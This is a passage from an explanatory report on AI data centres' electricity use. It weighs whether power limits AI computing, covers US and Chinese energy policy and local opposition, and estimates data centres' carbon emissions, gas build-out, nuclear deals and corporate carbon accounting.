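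If chip makers sell everything they can make, an extra gigawatt increases the world's AI computing only by running chips that would otherwise sit idle for lack of power. Two executives have described a shortage of power, though neither gave figures. Satya Nadella said in a podcast in late 2025 that Microsoft had chips it could not plug in because it lacked data centres with power. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy.

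Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, while the IEA's figure for AI-focused data centres that year comes to an average of 18 GW. Epoch counts maximum power at the end of the year, after many new chips had arrived, whereas the IEA's figure is an average over the whole year and leaves out AI in ordinary data centres. The 12 GW difference therefore does not mean that 12 GW of chips were idle. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also reports in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Buyers would be unlikely to keep ordering at that rate if they could not install and power most of the chips.

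| Would one more gigawatt produce more AI computing? | 2026 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| At one site | Often, where the building is ready before the connection | Probably, at the largest campuses |
| In the United States | Somewhat, for companies with chips waiting | Quite possibly, if chip output grows faster than the power supply |
| In the world | Little, because memory limits the number of chips | Uncertain, because both supplies are expanding |

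The 2030 column depends on investments that companies are making now. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. If new factories end the memory shortage in 2028 but new American transmission lines are not finished until later, power could replace chips as the main limit on AI in the United States. Some chips would then go to countries with spare power.

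### Using the grid's spare capacity

Utilities build the grid for the few hours a year when demand peaks, which leaves much of its capacity unused the rest of the time. A Duke University study, which CFR's *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out* discusses, found room on the existing US grid for 76 GW of new data centres if they cut their use during peaks amounting to about 22 hours a year. *Bridging the Gap* (Long and Lee, 2025) gives a range of 76 to 126 GW for companies that can pause for a few hours at a time. Even 76 GW is more than the average power that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory forecasts all US data centres will draw in 2030.

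Giving up 22 hours of computing a year would cost $7.5 million per gigawatt, or 0.25% of the $3 billion in yearly server costs. Ostrovsky objects that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy. Operators must pause or move work without failing their customers, and spare power plants do not help a site whose local line is full. Still, utilities have begun to offer connections that they can interrupt when the grid is strained, and a company with $24 billion of equipment waiting for power has good reason to accept one.

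Developers can also split a training run between sites. In an October 2025 study, Epoch designed a 10 GW run using 23 data centres, each beside a gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, connected by a 4,800-kilometre fibre-optic ring. Each site would hold a copy of the model and work on its own share of a batch of data for about five seconds. The sites would then combine their results and update every copy, which would take less than a quarter of a second. This would add at most five days to a 100-day run. The network would cost about $410 million, well under 1% of the cost of the servers and buildings.

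Epoch doubts that these plants would be available, and it expects companies to prefer single large campuses because they are simpler to run. Its design still removes the need to find 10 GW in one place, which had looked like the most rigid limit on training, but it does not reduce the total power the country must supply.

### Public consent

Local opposition can stop a data centre from opening even when it has both power and chips. Arshad reports that on 3 November 2026, voters decided against data-centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in the United States. In a survey that summer, 61% of adults opposed new data centres in their area. The ballots are not a representative sample of the country, because such measures tend to reach a vote where opponents are already organised. Developers who lose in one county can also try another.

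Developers have less choice of where to build than the size of the country suggests. According to Kauf, they are building 21 large AI data centres in the country, 19 of them within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. People also oppose the gas plants and power lines that data centres need, which can worsen the power shortage. In *14 Ways of Looking at AI*, a former congressman argues that people will resist a power plant near their homes if they think its purpose is to replace them at work. Some local governments have suspended approval of new data centres. Faster, Please!, an economics newsletter, links to a report on lawsuits that call these moratoria unconstitutional.

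In Ireland, the limit covers the whole country. The grid operator effectively stopped connecting new data centres around Dublin after 2021. In December 2025 the energy regulator allowed new connections again, under strict conditions. A new data centre must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the capacity it requests, and must eventually cover 80% of its yearly use with new Irish renewable power. A developer who could not meet those terms would be unable to connect even if the Irish grid had an extra gigawatt.

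About 140 data centres proposed in Britain could together require 50 GW, according to the engineering institution IET, 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand. Much of this demand is probably speculative, and serious projects have to wait for grid connections while the grid operators separate them from the speculative ones.

### China and the security argument

AI's electricity demand has become a political issue in large part because of the belief that electricity could decide which country leads in AI. Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, toured the country's AI hubs in 2025 and wrote that people there treated energy as a "solved problem". Fortune (2025) reported this alongside a Goldman Sachs warning that the US grid could hold back AI's growth. A Chinese analysis that Ma (2025) published in translation likewise describes the American bottleneck as a simple lack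 of power. American AI companies make the argument too. Anthropic told policymakers in 2025 that the US AI sector would need at least 50 GW by 2028 and that the country's energy system was not equipped for such growth.

China has an advantage in power, but an extra gigawatt would do little there today because the country is short of advanced chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's Ascend chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that China has about 15% of the world's AI computing and forecasts a modest American lead. One site is weak evidence about a whole country, and the two countries' positions could change. If China learns to make enough good chips, or the United States sells it more of them, China could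 probably connect them to power faster than the United States could. Cheap power also makes less efficient chips more useful.

How much that would matter depends on whether countries are in a race to develop AI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead because authoritarian governments could use powerful AI for repression and to shift the balance of power. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* replies that AI has no finish line at which one country wins for good, noting that America's nuclear monopoly lasted four years. If Asia Society is right, a two-year wait for a grid connection is more a commercial loss than a national emergency. AI companies have a commercial interest in the race argument, whether or not it is true, because they would benefit from faster permits.

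Both recent US administrations accepted that electricity limits the growth of AI. In January 2025 President Biden ordered federal agencies to make government land available for very large AI data centres and the clean power to run them. In ChinaTalk's *Energy*, a former National Security Council director discusses the council's part in the work on energy permits. President Trump declared an energy emergency on taking office, and in July 2025 he replaced Biden's order with one that speeds up permits for data centres and favours power plants that can run on demand, such as gas and nuclear.

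Other parts of Trump's policy have made power scarcer. *Is The US Headed Toward An Electricity Crisis Of Its Own Making?* (Spector, 2026) reports that the administration blocked renewable projects, withdrew billions of dollars that Congress had set aside for the grid and clean energy, and helped end tax credits for wind and solar. Apricitas' *America's Electricity Gap* adds that the administration's tariffs exempt computers but apply to transformers, wires and batteries. Renewables have still grown fast, so these measures have only slowed the growth in supply. But if a year's delay matters as much as the security argument implies, it makes little sense to hold back solar panels and batteries, which developers can often install sooner than a new gas plant.

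In 2026 federal policy shifted towards making technology companies provide their own power. Axios' *Future of Energy* (2026) reported that in January Trump and several north-eastern governors pushed for an emergency auction in which those companies would in effect pay for new power plants. The voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge followed the same principle. America First Policy Institute's *Powering America's Future with Affordable, Reliable Electricity* calls for faster construction in the name of technological leadership and for data centres to pay their own way. Some states now require data centres to bring their own power. These policies may protect households, but they also lead more developers to buy the same scarce turbines and transformers. In July the Department of Energy described a "pressing need" for more transmission, which individual data-centre companies are poorly placed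 to build.

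## Whether AI's electricity use is a major climate problem

Developers who cannot get a grid connection often build gas plants, so the delays that slow AI down can also add to its emissions. Whether those emissions are a major climate problem depends on what "major" means. An industry that causes a small share of the world's emissions can still emit as much as a whole country, and emissions that are modest today can rise while other sectors have to cut theirs. A gas plant can also harm the people who live beside it even if it has little effect on the global climate.

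AI's electricity use accounts for a small share of global carbon dioxide emissions. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that generating electricity for data centres emitted 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, or 0.5% of global emissions from burning fuel. In April 2026 the IEA projected about 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions. Both figures cover all data centres, and AI accounts for only part of each.

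The United Kingdom emits less than 350 Mt in a year. The UN's climate panel estimates about 0.45°C of warming for every trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, so ten years at 350 Mt would warm the planet by less than 0.002°C. But almost any single industry looks harmless by that measure. Aviation causes only about 2.5% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, and few people conclude that airlines can ignore their share.

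The growth in data centres' emissions is a better reason to worry. The IEA expects emissions to rise between 2024 and 2030 in only a few sectors, including data centres, road transport and aviation. In its faster-growth Lift-Off case, data centres would add more emissions than any other sector, and by 2035 they would cause 4.5% of US emissions from burning fuel.

### What could raise the projection

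The IEA's projections assume that electricity gets much cleaner. Its figures for 2024 imply 0.43 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour (180 Mt ÷ 416 TWh). For 2035, its 2025 report projected 1,193 TWh of demand and, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025), 300 Mt of emissions. That is 0.25 kg per kilowatt-hour. If electricity stayed as dirty as in 2024, the same demand would cause about 515 Mt.

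Demand could also be higher. IEA staff estimate in RiEnergia that emissions would be 500 Mt in 2035 if companies adopt AI rapidly, and the agency now says demand could rise further after 2030. The projections leave out emissions from making chips, steel and cement for data centres, as e-mc2.gr's *Power-hungry AI data centres seen driving demand for fossil fuels* points out.

### The argument for alarm

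People who think the IEA's figures understate the problem usually rely on the premises that AI's electricity demand will grow quickly, that gas plants will supply most of the new electricity, and that the resulting emissions would not otherwise occur.

The argument depends on the difference between average and marginal emissions. Average emissions are a grid's total emissions divided by all the electricity it supplies. Marginal emissions are the extra emissions that extra demand causes. If new data centres use 100 TWh a year on a grid that averages 0.25 kg of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, the average method attributes 25 Mt of CO2 a year to them. But if the grid's wind farms and nuclear plants were already running at full output, gas plants must supply all the extra electricity. At 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour, the marginal emissions are 40 Mt a year.

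There is good evidence that demand will grow. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's forecast implies that US data centres will use 457 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024. If gas plants emitting 0.4 kg of CO2 per kilowatt-hour supplied all of this increase, they would emit 183 Mt of CO2, or 12% of the US power sector's emissions in 2025. Under the IEA's lower forecast of US growth, they would emit about 98 Mt.

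The premise about gas is more accurate for the United States than for the world. The IEA expected in 2025 that renewables would supply about half of the electricity added for data centres worldwide. Changemakr Asia reports that gas is the largest source of new supply in the United States, followed by renewables, and that China will use both coal and renewables.

It is harder to show that the emissions would not otherwise occur. Gas turbines are scarce, so a developer that buys one may be taking it from a utility elsewhere. That utility might build solar panels instead, making the net increase in emissions smaller, or keep an old coal plant open, making it larger. Investors say in PRI's *Report or address data center climate goals at Meta* that Meta's demand has already delayed the closure of a coal plant in Nebraska. In the European Union, power plants need emissions permits from a limited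 supply, so extra emissions from data centres should largely force cuts elsewhere. The United States has no such national limit, and the premise that the emissions are additional is mostly right there.

### How much gas companies will build

In *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, Martos (2026) of the non-profit Global Energy Monitor counts 378 GW of US gas plants in development, including 189 GW that would supply data centres directly. Building them all would enlarge the country's gas fleet by two-thirds. But only 52 GW is under construction, including 17 GW for data centres, and more than half of the data-centre capacity has no named turbine or engine maker. Michael Thomas of the research firm Cleanview says in Human Progress' *US data centers are driving a surge in gas-fired power projects* that about 30% of proposed US gas projects have historically reached operation.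 Rives and Dlin (2026) report that plans for new US fossil-fuel plants slowed in the second quarter of 2026.

*Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (Day and Chediak, 2026) gives the most alarming estimate. It calculates that 99 proposed on-site plants, with 126 GW of capacity, would emit 318 Mt a year if they ran at 60% of capacity. That is nearly as much as the IEA projects for all the world's data centres in 2035. But the plants would generate about 660 TWh a year, slightly more than Lawrence Berkeley expects all US data centres to use in 2030, so developers are unlikely to need them all by then. If developers built 30% of the capacity, it would emit 95 Mt a year. The IEA forecasts 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas worldwide by 2030, which would emit 38 to 68 Mt a year at the same emissions per gigawatt.

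Two of these projects are plants in west Texas, one for Amazon and one for Microsoft. According to regulatory filings cited by Day and Chediak, they could together emit up to 45 Mt a year, a quarter of what all data centres emitted in 2024.

On-site plants also tend to be dirtier than other gas plants. Developers who cannot get efficient combined-cycle plants, which use waste heat to generate more electricity, are buying engines and simpler turbines. Martos finds that engines and simpler turbines make up nearly half of the gas capacity proposed for data centres, compared with 17% for other gas projects worldwide. Day and Chediak's estimate implies emissions of 0.48 kg per kilowatt-hour, a fifth more than in the example above.

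Methane leaks add to the warming caused by gas-fired power plants. Burning a kilogram of methane, the main component of natural gas, produces 2.75 kg of carbon dioxide. A kilogram that leaks unburned warms the planet as much as about 30 kg of carbon dioxide over a century, or about 80 kg over 20 years. If 2% of the gas leaks before it reaches a power plant that emits 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the leaks raise the plant's effective emissions to 0.49 kg measured over a century, or 0.64 kg over 20 years. Estimates of the US leak rate vary, and at 1% the leaks would add half as much.

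Gas plants commonly run for 30 years or more, so one that opens in 2028 could still be emitting after 2050, a problem climate advocates call lock-in. Particle News' *Data centers drive US gas power boom* gives an estimate of 12.1 billion tonnes of emissions over the lifetime of the 252 GW of gas plants in development in January 2026, if developers build every plant. A developer could keep an on-site plant only as a backup once the grid connection arrives, but an owner who has paid for the plant has a reason to keep running it.

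Supporters of gas point out that it is available at any hour and emits less than half as much carbon dioxide as coal. But a new gas plant cuts emissions only if it replaces coal, and plants built for new data centres mostly serve new demand.

### Air pollution near data centres

Gas turbines that power data centres can pollute the air nearby, however small the data centre's share of global emissions. xAI installed turbines, reportedly without pollution controls, to power its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Ostrovsky cites an analysis for *TIME* by University of Tennessee researchers, who found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods after the turbines arrived. The Southern Environmental Law Center, acting for the civil-rights group NAACP, argued that xAI needed air permits for the turbines, which local officials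 had treated as temporary equipment that was exempt.

The Memphis evidence shows harm at one site, and many data centres don't run generators day to day or are far from any town. Pollution controls are well established, so regulators could prevent much of this harm without waiting for a cleaner grid.

### Nuclear and renewable power

Technology companies often present nuclear power as their long-term alternative to gas. Some of their deals add power to the grid, while others are for power from plants that were already running. The dates below are the companies' announced targets.

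| Buyer | Deal | Target date | Does it add power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Restart of a Three Mile Island reactor, 835 MW | 2027 | Yes, the reactor closed in 2019 |
| Google | Restart of Duane Arnold in Iowa, 615 MW | 2029 | Yes, the plant closed in 2020 |
| Google | New Kairos reactors, up to 500 MW | 2030 to 2035 | Yes, if Kairos builds them |
| Amazon | Susquehanna in Pennsylvania, 1,920 MW | Deliveries until 2042 | No, the plant is already running |
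| Amazon | New X-energy reactors in Washington state, up to 960 MW | Early 2030s | Yes, if X-energy builds them |
| Meta | Clinton in Illinois, 1,121 MW | 2027 | Only 30 MW from an upgrade |
| Meta | New Oklo and TerraPower reactors | 2030 to 2032 at the earliest | Yes, if the companies build them |

When Amazon buys power from Susquehanna, the plant's other customers have to get theirs elsewhere, often from gas. Amazon's data centre then looks clean while emissions rise on the rest of the grid. Meta's Clinton deal is easier to defend, because the state subsidy that kept the plant open runs out in 2027 and the plant might have closed without a new buyer.

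The two reactor restarts could supply about 11 TWh a year, 2.5% of the growth in electricity use that Lawrence Berkeley forecasts for US data centres by 2030. Most of the new reactors will start up later, if at all. Nuclear power therefore cannot replace much gas this decade.

Wind and solar farms are quicker to build. The IEA estimates that renewables already supply over a quarter of data centres' electricity. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) records agreements for more than 12 GW of new clean energy in 2025, the company's largest yearly total. If that were all wind and solar averaging 30% of capacity, it would generate about 32 TWh a year. Google's data centres used 42 TWh in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026). But data centres also need power on still nights, and most batteries discharge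 within a few hours, so developers often pair renewables with gas or grid power.

### Company emissions and pledges

The biggest technology companies made their climate pledges before the AI boom, and their emissions are now moving away from them.

| Company | Latest yearly emissions | Rise in a year | Rise since baseline | Pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 18.8 Mt | 18% | 81% since 2019 | Net zero by 2030 |
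| Microsoft | 20.3 Mt | 25% | 58% since 2020 | Carbon negative by 2030 |
| Amazon | 80.9 Mt | 16% | 58% since 2019 | Net zero by 2040 |

Google's total comes from Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report*. The increases come from ESG Dive and cover only the emissions that Google counts towards its target. Microsoft's figures come from The Next Web's *Microsoft promised to be carbon negative. Its emissions just jumped 25%*. Amazon publishes its own total, which includes its delivery business. Trellis' *Amazon stays stubborn on net zero pledge* reports that emissions from Amazon's purchased electricity rose by 34% in 2025. Amazon's sustainability chief told McDonnell (2026) that the company's footprint will keep rising for years (*Amazon's rising carbon footprint 'not a one-year story,' CSO says*).

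Meta still aims to reach net zero emissions across its supply chain by 2030. It says its own operations have had net zero emissions since 2020 because it buys enough renewable electricity to match its yearly use, according to GreentechLead's *Meta Platforms Sustainability Report 2025*. That claim depends on how Meta counts emissions from electricity.

### Two ways to count the same electricity

Suppose a company uses 10 TWh a year on a grid that emits 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour. Its location-based emissions are 4 Mt. If it also buys certificates for 10 TWh of wind power, its market-based emissions can be zero, even though its data centres draw the same electricity from the same grid.

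For 2025, Ernst & Young lists 15.1 Mt of location-based emissions for Google's parent company, Alphabet, but only 2.8 Mt of market-based emissions. Contracts removed 93% of the location-based figure in North America but 16% in Asia and the Pacific. Google's total is 18.8 Mt using the market-based figure and would be 31.2 Mt using the location-based one.

Market-based accounting rewards a company that signs a long contract for a new wind farm, which may help the developer get a loan to build it. But a certificate from an old hydroelectric dam counts just as much, even though the dam would have run anyway. Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) announced a pause in buying certificates of this kind to put the company's money into new power. Emissions from purchased energy then rose from nearly 2% to 13% of Microsoft's total. This rise accounts for more than half of the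 company's 4.1 Mt increase, so much of it may reflect stricter accounting rather than new pollution.

Even certificates from new plants can hide emissions, because companies usually match the electricity they buy to the electricity they use over a whole year. Data centres run all night, when solar farms produce nothing. If the company in the example buys 10 TWh of solar power and only 4 TWh arrives in hours when its data centres can use it, hourly matching would leave 6 TWh uncovered, or 2.4 Mt of emissions. Google reports that it matches 100% of its yearly electricity use with renewables, but carbon-free power covered only 65% of its data centres' use on an hourly basis in 2025, according to S&P Global.

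The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, whose rules most large companies follow, proposed in October 2025 that market-based claims should require clean power generated in the same hour the company uses electricity, and on a grid that can deliver it. Google has long supported hourly matching. Amazon and Meta belong to the Emissions First Partnership, which would rather credit companies for the emissions their purchases avoid. They argue that a solar farm avoids more emissions on a coal-heavy grid in India than in California, where solar power is already plentiful at midday. They are right, but nobody can measure avoided emissions directly, since they depend on what would have happened without the purchase. Hourly matching is easier to check, though it may discourage companies from paying for clean power where it would cut emissions most.

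### The researchers' critique

Some AI researchers object less to the size of AI's emissions than to who is harmed by them and who knows about them. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and their co-authors argued that the people who benefit least from large language models are often the most exposed to climate change. They urged developers to weigh the environmental harm before building larger models. Because this objection is about fairness, it applies even if AI produces a small share of global emissions.

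Sasha Luccioni, who studies AI's environmental effects, has concentrated on developers' failure to disclose them. In *Misinformation by Omission* (2025), she and her colleagues found that 84% of the language-model use they examined was of models whose developers had disclosed nothing about the models' environmental impact.

Defenders of the industry reply that critics have exaggerated the harm. *Stochastic Parrots* repeated an estimate that one search for a better model design had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and Google researchers later calculated that the estimate was 88 times too high. The correction was important, but it also supports Luccioni's point, because outsiders had to guess at numbers that Google had. Disclosure has improved. Google has published energy use per prompt, but only the median, and Microsoft now reports data-centre energy and water use by metropolitan area.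 Neither disclosure shows how much of the company's electricity goes to AI.

Claude Turmes, a former energy minister of Luxembourg, made a similar criticism of the IEA. Bentley's *Report estimates AI energy demands will quadruple in the next few years* quotes him calling the agency's 2025 report "a welcome gift to the new Trump administration" and to technology companies. He wanted recommendations on how to regulate data centres. The companies do have access to the agency, and staff of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia reviewed its 2026 report, but the IEA also lists Luccioni and Jonathan Koomey among the reviewers.

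### Whether AI could cut more emissions than it causes

The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, or 3% of the energy the world's consumers use. That is about 3,600 TWh, three times the electricity the IEA's 2025 report expected data centres to use that year. In the same report, the IEA estimated that these uses could cut emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, four times the 350 million tonnes it now projects for data centres. The savings would come from measures such as adjusting heating and cooling in buildings, planning better routes for lorries, and running factories more efficiently.

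These estimates assume that companies adopt AI widely. The IEA found no momentum towards adoption on that scale. In its 2026 survey of energy companies, the largest barrier was a lack of digital skills. A quarter of the potential savings would offset the projected emissions. The IEA calculates that breaking even would require adoption across about a third of energy-intensive industry, a quarter of high-tech industry and 15% of other light industry.

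Language models would contribute little to these savings. Ostrovsky notes that many would come from traditional machine learning, which needs far less computing than a chatbot. Google says that nine of its products helped others avoid 41 Mt in 2025, more than twice its own emissions. They include Nest thermostats, fuel-efficient routes in Google Maps and data for planning solar panels, and none is a chatbot. Google could offer most of them without the data centres it is building for large language models, so the savings do little to justify those data centres' emissions. Language models may do more by speeding up research into batteries or new materials, an effect that the IEA's estimate leaves out.

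AI could also increase emissions indirectly. The IEA calculates that economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035, enough to cancel much or all of the 3% saving. Self-driving cars could use a fifth less fuel per kilometre but draw passengers away from buses and trains.

Oil and gas companies also use AI. They were among the first buyers of supercomputers, which help them find new deposits (Renewable Watch, *Energy and AI*, 2025). AI can help them detect methane leaks, which cuts emissions, but it can also make extraction cheaper. The IEA calculates that if oil became $10 a barrel cheaper, people would burn enough extra fuel to match the emissions of 20 million cars. At 2 to 4.6 tonnes a car each year, that is 40 to 90 Mt a year. The $10 is an illustration, not a forecast of AI's effect on oil prices. Google's 41 Mt estimate covers the benefits of chosen products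 and does not subtract emissions from any extra oil and gas that customers extract using its computing services.
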